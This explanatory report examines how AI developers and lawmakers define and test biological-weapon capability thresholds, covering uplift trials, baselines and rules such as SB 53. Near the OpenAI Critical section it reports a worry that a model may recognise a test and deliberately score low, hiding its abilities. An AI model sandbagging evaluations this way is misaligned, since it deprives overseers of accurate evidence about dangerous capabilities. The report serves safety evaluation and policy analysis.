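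*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3. The company had begun preparing the ASL-3 safeguards after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was well below the threshold but had improved somewhat on proxy tasks for biological weapons. It decided then to give its next most advanced model stronger protections, even if tests had not yet shown they were necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them, and it expected to learn from running them. Because part of the decision came before the tests, the release of Opus 4 under ASL-3 is weaker evidence of the model's abilities than it may appear.

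The tests gave some grounds for caution. Opus 4 clearly outperformed 3.7 Sonnet on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers said it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a companion model, improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's finding that expert testers saw "substantially increased risk in certain parts" of the route to a biological weapon. But both new models also made critical errors that would have stopped many actors from succeeding. A model that helps substantially with some stages but makes critical errors at others could meet one definition of CBRN-3 and not the other.

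Anthropic also had to rule out CBRN-4, and concluded on fairly narrow evidence that Opus 4 did not need the still stricter ASL-4 safeguards. Only one expert did the red teaming (adversarial testing) for CBRN-4. Some scores on computational biology tasks exceeded Anthropic's cutoff for ruling out ASL-4, though the models may have done well partly by recalling material they had already seen. Anthropic conceded that it was hard to say what level of ability would require ASL-4.

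The specialists whom Anthropic consulted, including people from Deloitte and SecureBio, said that the work behind the threats it had prioritised generally requires a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently has one or more bottlenecks. They thought a model would contribute mostly by helping over a long period and many conversations. Anthropic therefore aimed its new safeguards at sustained help and didn't try to block every commonly available fact. The estimate of difficulty influenced both the design of the safeguards and the decision to apply them.

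Anthropic also considered how many people might get help. When it revised its security standard that same month, it reasoned that the CBRN-3 danger came mainly from large numbers of users gaining access to a model without its safeguards, and that a few employees who might steal a model would add little to that risk. Its new classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, although CBRN-3 also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic later said it had concentrated on biology because of the potential consequences, so severity as well as difficulty determined where the safeguards went first.

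Anthropic left open the possibility of going back to ASL-2. Its *Activating ASL-3 protections* says the policy allows the company to use a higher standard than it is sure a model needs, and to remove or adjust the protections if further study shows that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic intended to keep studying several uncertainties, including how long someone would need access to a model to benefit from it, how many potential attackers there are, and whether the misuse routes were becoming more or less complex.

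### The planning trial

Anthropic tested Opus 4 with biology questions, longer tasks, expert red teaming and an uplift trial. The trial is closest to the comparison in CBRN-3 because it measured what people did with and without the model.

Anthropic recruited the participants through two contractors, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Participants had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 members. A control group had only basic internet resources, while another group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

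The control group scored 25 per cent on average. The group with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as much, or about 63 per cent. Anthropic had set a threshold of five times the control group's score, which would indicate significant additional risk. Opus 4's result was well below that threshold, but Anthropic still considered it too high to rule out the need for ASL-3.

With such small groups, the ratio is uncertain. If each group had nine people, and scores within each group had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.6 to 5.4. A trial of that size could show that the model made a difference, but not that the true ratio was below five.

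The score also measures the quality of a plan, not the chance that it would work. Suppose a plan needs three independent steps, and the percentage score equals the chance of getting each one right. Someone with a score of 25 per cent would get all three right 1.6 per cent of the time, and someone with 63 per cent would do so about 25 per cent of the time. Raising the score two and a half times would therefore make a sound plan 16 times as likely. But if every participant missed the same essential step, the model could double or triple the scores without producing a workable plan.

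The conditions also differed from those in the policy. CBRN-3 allows an attacker up to a year and includes producing and deploying the weapon, while the volunteers spent at most two days on paper plans. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, the trial probably exaggerates the model's effect. But it could also understate the effect, because two days may be too little time to learn to use a model well, and a persistent attacker could return to it with every new problem. The policy's baseline is the online resources of 2023, and unless the organisers excluded everything published since, the control group had access to newer material. If that material helped the group, the measured uplift would be lower than the uplift over the 2023 baseline.

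### Where the cut-offs came from

Version 2.2 of the policy contains no fivefold bar. In June 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which found it unclear where Anthropic's cut-offs came from.

Part of Epoch AI's criticism is arithmetic. The control group's average score was 25 per cent, and five times that is 125 per cent, so no model could reach the threshold if the maximum score was 100 per cent. The scale may have gone higher, but then readers need to know its maximum to interpret the result. If the maximum was 100 per cent, the greatest possible ratio was 4, and help from Opus 4 closed about half the gap between the control group's average and a perfect plan. Described that way, the result seems much closer to a reason for concern.

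A threshold based on a ratio depends heavily on how well people do without the model, as the following table shows for a test with a maximum score of 100 per cent.

| Control group's average | Highest possible ratio | Score needed for a fivefold ratio | Ratio if the model adds 38 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 50% | 4.8 |
| 20% | 5 | 100% | 2.9 |
| 25% | 4 | 125% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 250% | 1.8 |

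Recruiting more knowledgeable volunteers, or giving the control group better sources, would therefore make a model look safer even if it raised scores by just as many points. This makes the participants' background important, but Anthropic did not explicitly state their level of skill and experience.

One argument for using a ratio is that, if the number of attempts stays the same, a model that makes success five times as likely also makes successful attacks five times as frequent. But this argument applies to the chance of success, and the trial measured plan scores. It also doesn't explain why the limit should be fivefold. Opus 4 would have exceeded a limit of twice the control group's score. Choosing between a twofold and a fivefold limit requires estimating how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed without the model, and deciding how much additional harm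 is acceptable.

Anthropic's footnotes had admitted the underlying problem a month before the criticism appeared, but they didn't explain the fivefold figure. The company's main protection against a badly chosen threshold was its rule for doubtful cases, which allowed it to apply ASL-3 to a model that had scored only half of what the threshold required. A threshold that is too high does less damage under that rule, provided that decision-makers don't wait for a model to reach it before becoming concerned.

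Knowledge tests could not settle the question either. Epoch AI found that two of the three benchmarks it discussed were largely saturated: models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could hardly distinguish them. On most public multiple-choice tests of this kind, models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023 but later clearly outscored them. One of the three benchmarks may also have measured practical laboratory knowledge poorly, because its designers built it to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models. Once models outscore the experts, evaluators have to rely on trials and expert judgement, where cut-offs are harder to justify.

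In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive common minimum thresholds from expected harm. They write that companies have set their thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification", and often rely on internal tests that outsiders can't check. For biological weapons, they found the public evidence too thin to support any number. This makes Anthropic's uncertainty easier to understand, but it also means nobody can currently show from public evidence that five was a better choice than two.

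### Known and novel weapons

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced both thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) distinguishes between weapons that already exist and new ones. The company's assessments call the resulting thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, where "CB" stands for "chemical and biological".

CB-1 keeps most of CBRN-3. The actor still has a basic technical background, and the model still has to help significantly with creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it. The new wording also requires "serious potential for catastrophic damages" but doesn't put a figure on the damage. The policy no longer mentions the year of work or the online resources of 2023 for this threshold. Without a stated baseline, a reader can't tell whether help counts as significant if the actor could have found it elsewhere. On a very literal reading, a model could cross CB-1 by clearly explaining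 widely available material.

The upper threshold has changed more. Anthropic revised it again in May 2026, and the July version keeps the revised wording.

| Policy version | Whom the model helps | What the model has to do | Least damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | A moderately resourced state programme | Raise a team of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly world-class level | Not stated |
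| 3.0 (February 2026) | Actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | Help significantly | Far beyond COVID-19 |
| 3.3 and 3.4 (from May 2026) | A well-resourced team | Take the place of a scarce, world-leading specialist across the whole project | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The May revision lowered the damage floor, so more weapons count, but it raised the amount of help a model must provide to reach the threshold. Four hypothetical models illustrate the effect.

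| What the model does for a well-resourced team | Version 3.0 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Helps significantly with a weapon that could do far more harm than COVID-19 | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Replaces the scarce specialist for such a weapon | Crossed | Crossed |
| Helps significantly with a weapon that could do about as much harm as COVID-19 | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Replaces the scarce specialist for such a weapon | Not crossed | Crossed |

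Anthropic said that the revision would make the threshold "better track the threat model of concern". According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, published by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in company documents, Anthropic described the revision in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 as a clarification, not a change of substance. The revision may reflect what the company had meant all along. But the published wordings differ on whether the first and last of the four models meet the threshold, and developers are likely to build the first kind sooner, since helping an expert is easier than replacing one.

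The revision does make the threshold more specific. Anyone applying the February wording had to decide what counted as significant help for a team that already had experts. With the May wording, evaluators can ask whether a particular team could do without a particular kind of person. In principle, they could run a trial that gives some teams the model and others a leading specialist, much like Karnofsky's experiment with human advisers. The new wording also restores the 2023 baseline for CB-2.

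### How a model can help experts and stay below CB-2

Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview before the May revision and concluded that it had probably crossed CB-1, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on the company's thresholds. The model could give specific, actionable information that saved even experts substantial time. But Anthropic judged that it had not crossed CB-2, according to *Section 2* of the notes.

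The two judgements may appear to conflict, since saving experts substantial time sounds like significant help to a team with expert support. Under the February wording, they could both be true if the time saved didn't amount to significant help with a *novel* weapon, or if the weapons in question weren't capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Under the May wording, they could also both be true if the model helps the specialist but can't do the specialist's job.

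Suppose a well-funded team has a 2 per cent chance of developing a novel weapon without help, a 20 per cent chance if it recruits one of the world's leading specialists, and a 6 per cent chance if it uses a model instead. The model triples the team's chances, which most people would call significant help. But it adds only 4 of the 18 percentage points that the specialist would add, so it doesn't come close to replacing the specialist and remains below CB-2.

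In the same example, if a successful attack killed 7 million people, the number of confirmed deaths from COVID-19, the 4 percentage points that the model adds to the chance of success would mean 280,000 more expected deaths per attempt. A threshold based on expected harm might therefore require stronger safeguards long before the model could replace anyone. Anthropic's threshold would come too late in this case unless such teams were extremely rare or other defences were likely to stop them.

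A model can also fall short of CB-2 because of a single bottleneck. The threshold requires that a team be able to complete the whole project with the model where it would otherwise need the specialist. A model could greatly speed up most stages and still leave the team dependent on a specialist it can't recruit. The time saved would make little difference to whether that team succeeded, though it would greatly help a team that already had the specialist.

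This reasoning depends on an estimate of difficulty that is part of the threshold. Anthropic states that scarce expertise is currently "the primary barrier" to developing novel weapons of this kind. If the main barrier is instead organisation, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work on state programmes suggests, a model that replaced the specialist might add less danger than Anthropic fears. If ordinary scientists could do the work with somewhat better advice, a model could be dangerous well before it matched a world leader. The policy doesn't give its evidence for the claim, so readers can't tell how much of that evidence comes from past programmes, specialists' judgement or secret information.

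The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected a model that crossed CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 safeguards, which the company had not yet specified. Under version 3, as Williams and Freund note, it commits to maintaining at least ASL-3 protections at both thresholds, whatever its competitors do. If a model crossed CB-2, Anthropic would extend protections of that strength to a wider range of uses and give policymakers recommendations about the most worrying misuse routes. It also recommends that developers defend such a model against well-resourced attackers, but it doesn't commit to doing so alone.

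Mythos Preview probably crossed CB-1, but this required no sudden change because Anthropic had introduced the relevant safeguards a year earlier for a model it was unsure about. Nothing comparable is in place between the two thresholds, where a model may already be useful to experts. The post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* suggests adding warning levels there, based on how much a model reduces particular bottlenecks.

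## The same bar in other companies' policies and in law

Several other companies have set thresholds at roughly the same level as Anthropic's. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum compared the policies of six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and found that they used slight variations of the same biological threshold. A model reaches this threshold if, compared with other available resources, it can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to "obtain, produce, or deploy biological threats". Anthropic, Google and Meta have since rewritten their policies, and laws in California, New York and the European Union have added their own definitions.

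### What the companies left open in 2025

All six companies fully agreed on only one point, that developers should measure how much a model helps people with little skill. Some also had thresholds for trained scientists or state programmes. The companies largely agreed that no single test can show whether a model has crossed a threshold, so developers should judge several kinds of evidence together.

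The Frontier Model Forum listed the questions that remained: what "significantly enable" means, which baseline to use, how much evidence is enough, and how test results translate into risk. The answers determine where the threshold lies. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI's wording for not specifying whether a model has to enable 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. If 100,000 novices tried, 10 would succeed in the first case and all 100,000 in the second.

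In 2025, Amazon and Meta were slightly more specific about how often people must succeed. Amazon's threshold required that a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, and Meta's required that small groups could "consistently" carry out the laboratory work. If 1 novice in 20 succeeded with a model's help, that would hardly be reliable, but OpenAI might still call the help meaningful.

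### The current wording

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. The company announced a rewrite in August 2026, but the events that prompted it concerned cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), and OpenAI was still classifying models as High or Critical in November. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of its policy. Microsoft's wording below is as the Frontier Model Forum recorded it in May 2025.

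| Company and level | Actor | Weapon | Baseline | Degree of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Known | Tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance that enables the actor to create the weapon |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Novel and highly dangerous; for a model working alone, also known agents under regulation | Not stated | Enables the expert to develop it, or the model completes the technical work alone |
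| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Low to medium resources | Not specified | No generative AI | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Google, tracked level | Low to medium resources | Not specified | No generative AI | Uplift that creates a material risk of "significant but not severe harm" |
| Microsoft, High | An expert, or someone of medium skill | Novel for the expert, known for the other | Not stated | "Meaningful uplift" |
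| Microsoft, Critical | An expert, or someone of low skill | Novel and highly dangerous for the expert, known for the other | Not stated | "Meaningful uplift" for the expert, "significantly" lower barriers for the other |
| Meta, High | Three scenarios, from small groups with little skill to well-resourced experts | Known for the first two, novel for the third | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | The model could "substantially contribute" |

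Meta also has a Critical level. A model reaches it if it could "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios and Meta can't reduce the risk in the planned deployment. A model also reaches it if merely continuing to develop the model could contribute substantially to a scenario. Microsoft also has a Medium level, for a model that gives an expert some help with a known weapon.

Google describes the actor by resources and the other three mainly by skill, so their thresholds can cover different people. An experienced biologist with little money falls under Google's threshold but not under OpenAI's High, which concerns novices. A rich amateur is a novice for OpenAI but may have too much money for Google's definition. Google also uses the actor's limits to decide how well to protect a model's weights. It reasons that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be capable of the most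 sophisticated theft, so it recommends defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

The thresholds also cover different weapons. Google and Microsoft include all four CBRN categories, while Meta covers only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a separate research category, for dangers it doesn't yet think meet its criteria for close tracking. If a model could help substantially with these weapons, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government, partly because the information is classified.

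The tracked level is new in version 3.1. Google applies the same general process to it as to the higher level, with safeguards in proportion to the smaller harm, but doesn't require a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable). For the higher level, Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below the actual threshold, so that a model doesn't reach that level unnoticed between rounds of tests.

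### One model, different verdicts

Google's threshold used to resemble OpenAI's. In May 2025 it applied to a model that could "significantly assist" an actor with few resources and so substantially increase the ability to cause mass casualties. The 2026 version is based on how much expected harm the model adds, so it is part capability threshold and part risk threshold.

Suppose a new model raises a novice's chance of making a known weapon from 5 to 40 per cent, measured against either company's baseline. If twenty novices try each year and each success kills 10 people, the model adds 7 successes and 70 expected deaths a year. That help is meaningful by almost any standard, so on a literal reading the model reaches OpenAI's High level. Google doesn't publish a figure for severe harm, but if severe harm started at 1,000 deaths, the model would be far below Google's level 1, though it might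 still reach the tracked level.

The same model might also help skilled teams with moderate resources to use a much deadlier known weapon. If it raises their chance of success from 30 to 60 per cent, two teams try each year, and each success kills 5,000 people, the model adds an expected 0.6 successes and 3,000 deaths a year.

| | Help for novices, 70 expected deaths | Help for skilled teams, 3,000 expected deaths |
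|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Below High, because the actors aren't novices |
| Google | Below level 1 | Level 1 |
| Microsoft | High or Critical | Medium, because the weapon is known |
| Meta | Probably below High, because the harm isn't catastrophic | High |

OpenAI's documents are inconsistent. The High threshold refers only to "known biological or chemical threats", but the framework is meant for severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Later documents describe High as meaningfully helping a novice to create "severe biological harm". Under that wording, the model's help for novices would not reach High, and OpenAI and Google would agree.

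A threshold based on expected harm requires more estimates. Google has to judge how many people would try, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do, as well as what the model can do. It assesses these in "reference scenarios" that the framework doesn't describe. If the number of attempts in the example rose from 20 to 400 a year, the novices would account for 1,400 additional deaths, and an unchanged model would arguably cross level 1, depending on whether "severe scale" refers to the total or to each attack. OpenAI's wording avoids this problem, since the number of attempts doesn't affect whether a model can help a novice. But it also gives OpenAI no reason to distinguish a weapon that many people are trying to make from one that nobody wants.

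### The choice of baseline

The companies measure a model's help against three kinds of baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. Google and Meta exclude AI from the baseline but don't fix a year. In 2025 Amazon counted help only if it went beyond "other publicly available research or tools", which could include other companies' models.

| What novices can use | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
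|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 20 |
| Today's tools without AI | 60 |
| Today's tools and the AI models already available | 100 |
| All of these and the new model | 115 |

The new model's uplift is 95 successes against the 2021 baseline, 55 against today's tools without AI, and 15 against everything now available. If the developer accepts at most 90 added successes, as in the earlier examples, the model exceeds the limit only when measured against the 2021 baseline.

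Measuring uplift against 2021 includes help that has since become common. Of the 95 successes, 40 come from changes unrelated to AI, such as better public teaching material, and another 40 from models that people can already use. Safeguards on the new model would prevent only the last 15. The longer OpenAI keeps 2021 as the baseline, the more of the measured uplift will be beyond its control, and the more often it will restrict models for little benefit.

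A baseline that includes existing models avoids that, but it creates what the Frontier Model Forum calls a "shifting goalpost". The new model appears to add only 15 successes, even though AI as a whole has nearly doubled the number, from 60 to 115.

Excluding AI but otherwise using today's tools seems the best of the three for measuring what AI contributes. It counts the 55 successes that AI developers could prevent together and ignores the 40 that none of them could. But it will become harder to apply, because search engines and laboratory software increasingly contain AI and people use it to write public guides. Researchers who want a control group without AI have to decide which of these to remove. A fixed year is clearer in principle but also hard to apply, since researchers can't give volunteers the internet of 2021.

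In practice Google uses two baselines. It compares a model with a world without generative AI to decide whether the model has reached a threshold. When it decides whether the model is safe enough to release, it may also consider what other companies' models can do. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are equally capable and poorly protected. So a model with an uplift of 55 could cross the threshold and be released with lighter safeguards because it adds only 15 to what rivals already offer. Google acknowledges that some safeguards protect society only if the whole industry adopts them. Under this rule, a careful company has no reason to protect people against a danger that a careless competitor has already created, but it also avoids giving up useful products when doing so would protect hardly anyone.

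### OpenAI's decisions on High

When OpenAI published its framework in April 2025, it said that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable of posing severe biological risks. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* predicted that upcoming models would reach the framework's High threshold. It also said that access to laboratories and sensitive materials was still a barrier, but not an absolute one.

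In July 2025 OpenAI applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI acknowledged in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary. It gave the same reason for GPT-5 a month later, in a passage that ConductAtlas has preserved. As with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, the classification shows only that the company couldn't comfortably rule out the capability.

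The precaution has since become routine. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, the company treats all three models in that family as High capability in biology and chemistry and adapts its safeguards to what each can do.

OpenAI also uses numerical cut-offs, which it calls indicative, on individual tests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes how OpenAI applied them to GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development released in October 2026. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but refuses fewer questions whose answers could be used for both science and harm. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, the cut-off for High is 80 per cent.

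| Result on the knowledge test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Correct, with refusals not counted as correct | 63.3% | 78.3% |

The two models differ by 15 percentage points even though their weights are identical, so the raw score measures willingness to answer as well as knowledge. By that score, GPT-Rosalind-6 would fall just short of the cut-off. Because safety training may stop the model from showing what it knows, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts each refusal as a correct answer, which gives GPT-Rosalind-6 85.0 per cent. After the same adjustment, the model exceeds the cut-offs on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept it at High. The adjustment probably overstates the model's knowledge, since it would have got some of the refused questions wrong, but an overestimate is the safer error when the aim is to rule out a capability.

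OpenAI cautions that the tests measure particular capabilities and don't fully assess a model's ability to cause biological harm. A score of 80 per cent doesn't mean that 80 per cent of novices, or any particular share, would succeed with the model's help. The cut-off makes decisions more consistent across models, but it doesn't resolve the complaint that OpenAI never specified how many novices a model has to enable.

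### OpenAI's position on Critical

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could amplify existing paths to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Wrongly treating a model as Critical would be much more disruptive than wrongly treating it as High, because the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused work on Astra in August 2026 when it found that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity, and later released it with that classification.

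In its latest classification for biology and chemistry, in November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as High but not Critical, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of biological tests for the two levels. The models scored slightly lower than before on the tests for High and made small overall progress on those for Critical.

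*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the card's account of a test by Sequitur Research, which measured how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could complete without help. The project was equivalent to several weeks of work on harmless organisms. The test comes close to the part of the Critical definition that concerns a model working alone, but OpenAI has no indicative threshold yet for a worrying result, so the test can't determine whether the model has reached the Critical threshold. It also assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which few attackers would have.

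To test for help with novel weapons, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for dangerous ideas using a version of the model without safeguards. They concluded that it "shows weakness" in open-ended tests and does poorly at combining known concepts into something new. OpenAI is withholding the details as an information hazard. The experts used minimal prompts to imitate an attacker who lacks specialist knowledge and is just starting to look. But the Critical threshold concerns a model that enables an expert to develop a novel threat. The exercise is weak evidence about that threshold, because an expert could supply the creativity the model lacked and use the model for the rest.

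thezvi doubts that the models deserve to be Critical in biology but isn't confident that they don't. His main worry is that a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than its predecessor did. If a model can hide its ability in this way, a low score no longer supports a rule-out, and the developer would need evidence of some other kind.

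### Thresholds in law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way a model can do so is by providing "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon.

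New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally set the figure at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but amendments in 2026 brought its definition into line with California's. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, has no such figure. It describes the risk as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it.

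| | Help with weapons | Least harm | Who estimates the difficulty | Who may check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Expert-level assistance" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | The developer | The attorney general, for breaches of the law |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | The developer | The attorney general and a new state office |
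| EU Code of Practice | "Significantly" lower barriers or greater impact | No figure | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The European Commission's AI Office |

The American figure is far below the companies' own. An attack that killed 200 people would count as catastrophic under California law, but not as severe under OpenAI's definition, which starts at thousands. Under Karnofsky's rule, a lower damage floor can only make the threshold stricter. But California doesn't require safeguards at that point. Its definition determines which risks a developer must assess and write about, and the developer still chooses the threshold at which it will act. Google introduced its tracked level for less than severe harm a few months after SB 53 took effect. That may be a response to such laws, though Google doesn't say so.

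Both American laws also cover nuclear and radiological weapons, which Anthropic's main policy no longer mentions and Meta's policy leaves out. Anthropic has published a separate framework for complying with SB 53.

SB 53 has its own baseline, which doesn't count risk from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). Like Google's and Meta's baselines, this one excludes AI and changes over time. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's model gives it too, but it can point to a textbook. The wording fits single facts better than long conversations. If a model assembles scattered public material and then explains what went wrong in a user's experiment, every fact may be public even though nothing similar to the whole exists. Brent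 and McKelvey would see much of the danger in this kind of help.

None of these rules requires a public body to estimate how hard it is to make a weapon. California requires developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds and how they use third parties to assess the risk. Developers may redact the published text to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security if they explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full version for five years. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to follow the framework or making a false statement about catastrophic risk. But a developer who publishes a poorly justified threshold and sticks to it has probably broken no rule. In New York, a permanent office in the Department of Financial Services will receive developers' filings and could learn to compare them.

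The EU Code goes further, requiring companies that sign it to define measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, justify them, and leave a margin for uncertainty. They also have to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They send their framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, which can ask for more information, evaluate a model itself and, since August 2026, seek fines. The AI Office can therefore question a company's estimate of how hard a task is, as well as whether the company followed its own policy, provided it has specialists who can tell whether the estimate is reasonable. Meta declined to sign the Code, but the AI Act still applies to it, so it has to show in some other way that it has dealt with the same risks.

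## Trials that measure how much models help novices

Company policies and laws mostly leave developers to judge how much a model helps a novice. An uplift trial can measure this, at least for harmless work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices had eight weeks to work on a set of biology tasks. Half the novices had AI models and half had only the internet. Hardly anyone in either group finished the core tasks, and the models made no significant difference. In on-screen tests, however, models of the same generation helped novices a great deal.

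### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial. The volunteers had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates and half were in biological fields, so they resemble the people with a basic technical background whom company thresholds describe. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to the group with models and 76 to the group without.

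The volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions for five harmless proxy tasks. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for laboratory work someone could misuse. The organisers provided safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions beyond the goal of each task. Volunteers had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt a task as often as they liked.

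The control group could search the web, read papers and watch videos, but filters blocked chatbots and AI summaries. This is close to the baseline that Google and Meta use, which is today's tools without AI. The other group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The models included Claude Opus 4 and, from August, GPT-5. Their developers had released both with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

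Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but no authority over the design.

| Measure | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
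| Completed the core sequence (main measure) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the core task with the most successes | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (not significant) |
| Core sequence, estimated from all tasks together | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task of this kind, estimated from all tasks together | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

### What nine successes can show

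Only nine people completed the core sequence, so a few individuals could have changed the result. If three more people in the model group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.4 instead of 0.8.

Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8 per cent of the control group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would complete the sequence, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. Only 6.6 per cent of the control group completed it. At that rate, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12.4 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the rate, it would have needed at least 250 people in each group.

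A developer's conclusions therefore depend on how it words its threshold. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate of about 2 to 13 per cent. That range includes Karnofsky's example figure of 10 per cent, so the trial couldn't show whether novices with models were above or below it, even on harmless tasks. It also couldn't rule out that models double the success rate.

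The trial is more informative about absolute uplift. The published counts imply that models led to somewhere between about 100 fewer and about 70 more successes per 1,000 attempts. The developer in the earlier examples, who accepts at most 90 added successes, could have concluded that the models were within the limit on this proxy, but a developer whose limit was a doubling could not have drawn a conclusion from the same data.

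After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. For a typical task, the model estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42, with an 86 per cent probability that it helped at all. The interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62. This analysis was unplanned, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, though other versions of it gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

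A ratio for one task doesn't necessarily hold for a whole project. If models raised the chance of success by a factor of 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, they would raise the chance of completing all three by a factor of about 2.9. But in the same analysis the ratio for the core sequence was only 1.32, so there is no sign that the advantage multiplied this way.

The models did seem to help people make progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group completed the step. The model group also finished about six days sooner on the core task with the most successes. People who get further may eventually finish if they have more time. But the one step where the model group did not do better was the final step of a core task. A model that mainly helps people start may add few successes.

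### Tests on paper and on screen

Early tests on paper had found no uplift either. In January 2024 RAND published the results of an exercise in which teams playing attackers planned biological attacks, and concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk". According to AI CERTs, each team of three had up to 80 hours, and some had access to one of two models as well as the internet. Judges scored the plans on a nine-point scale.

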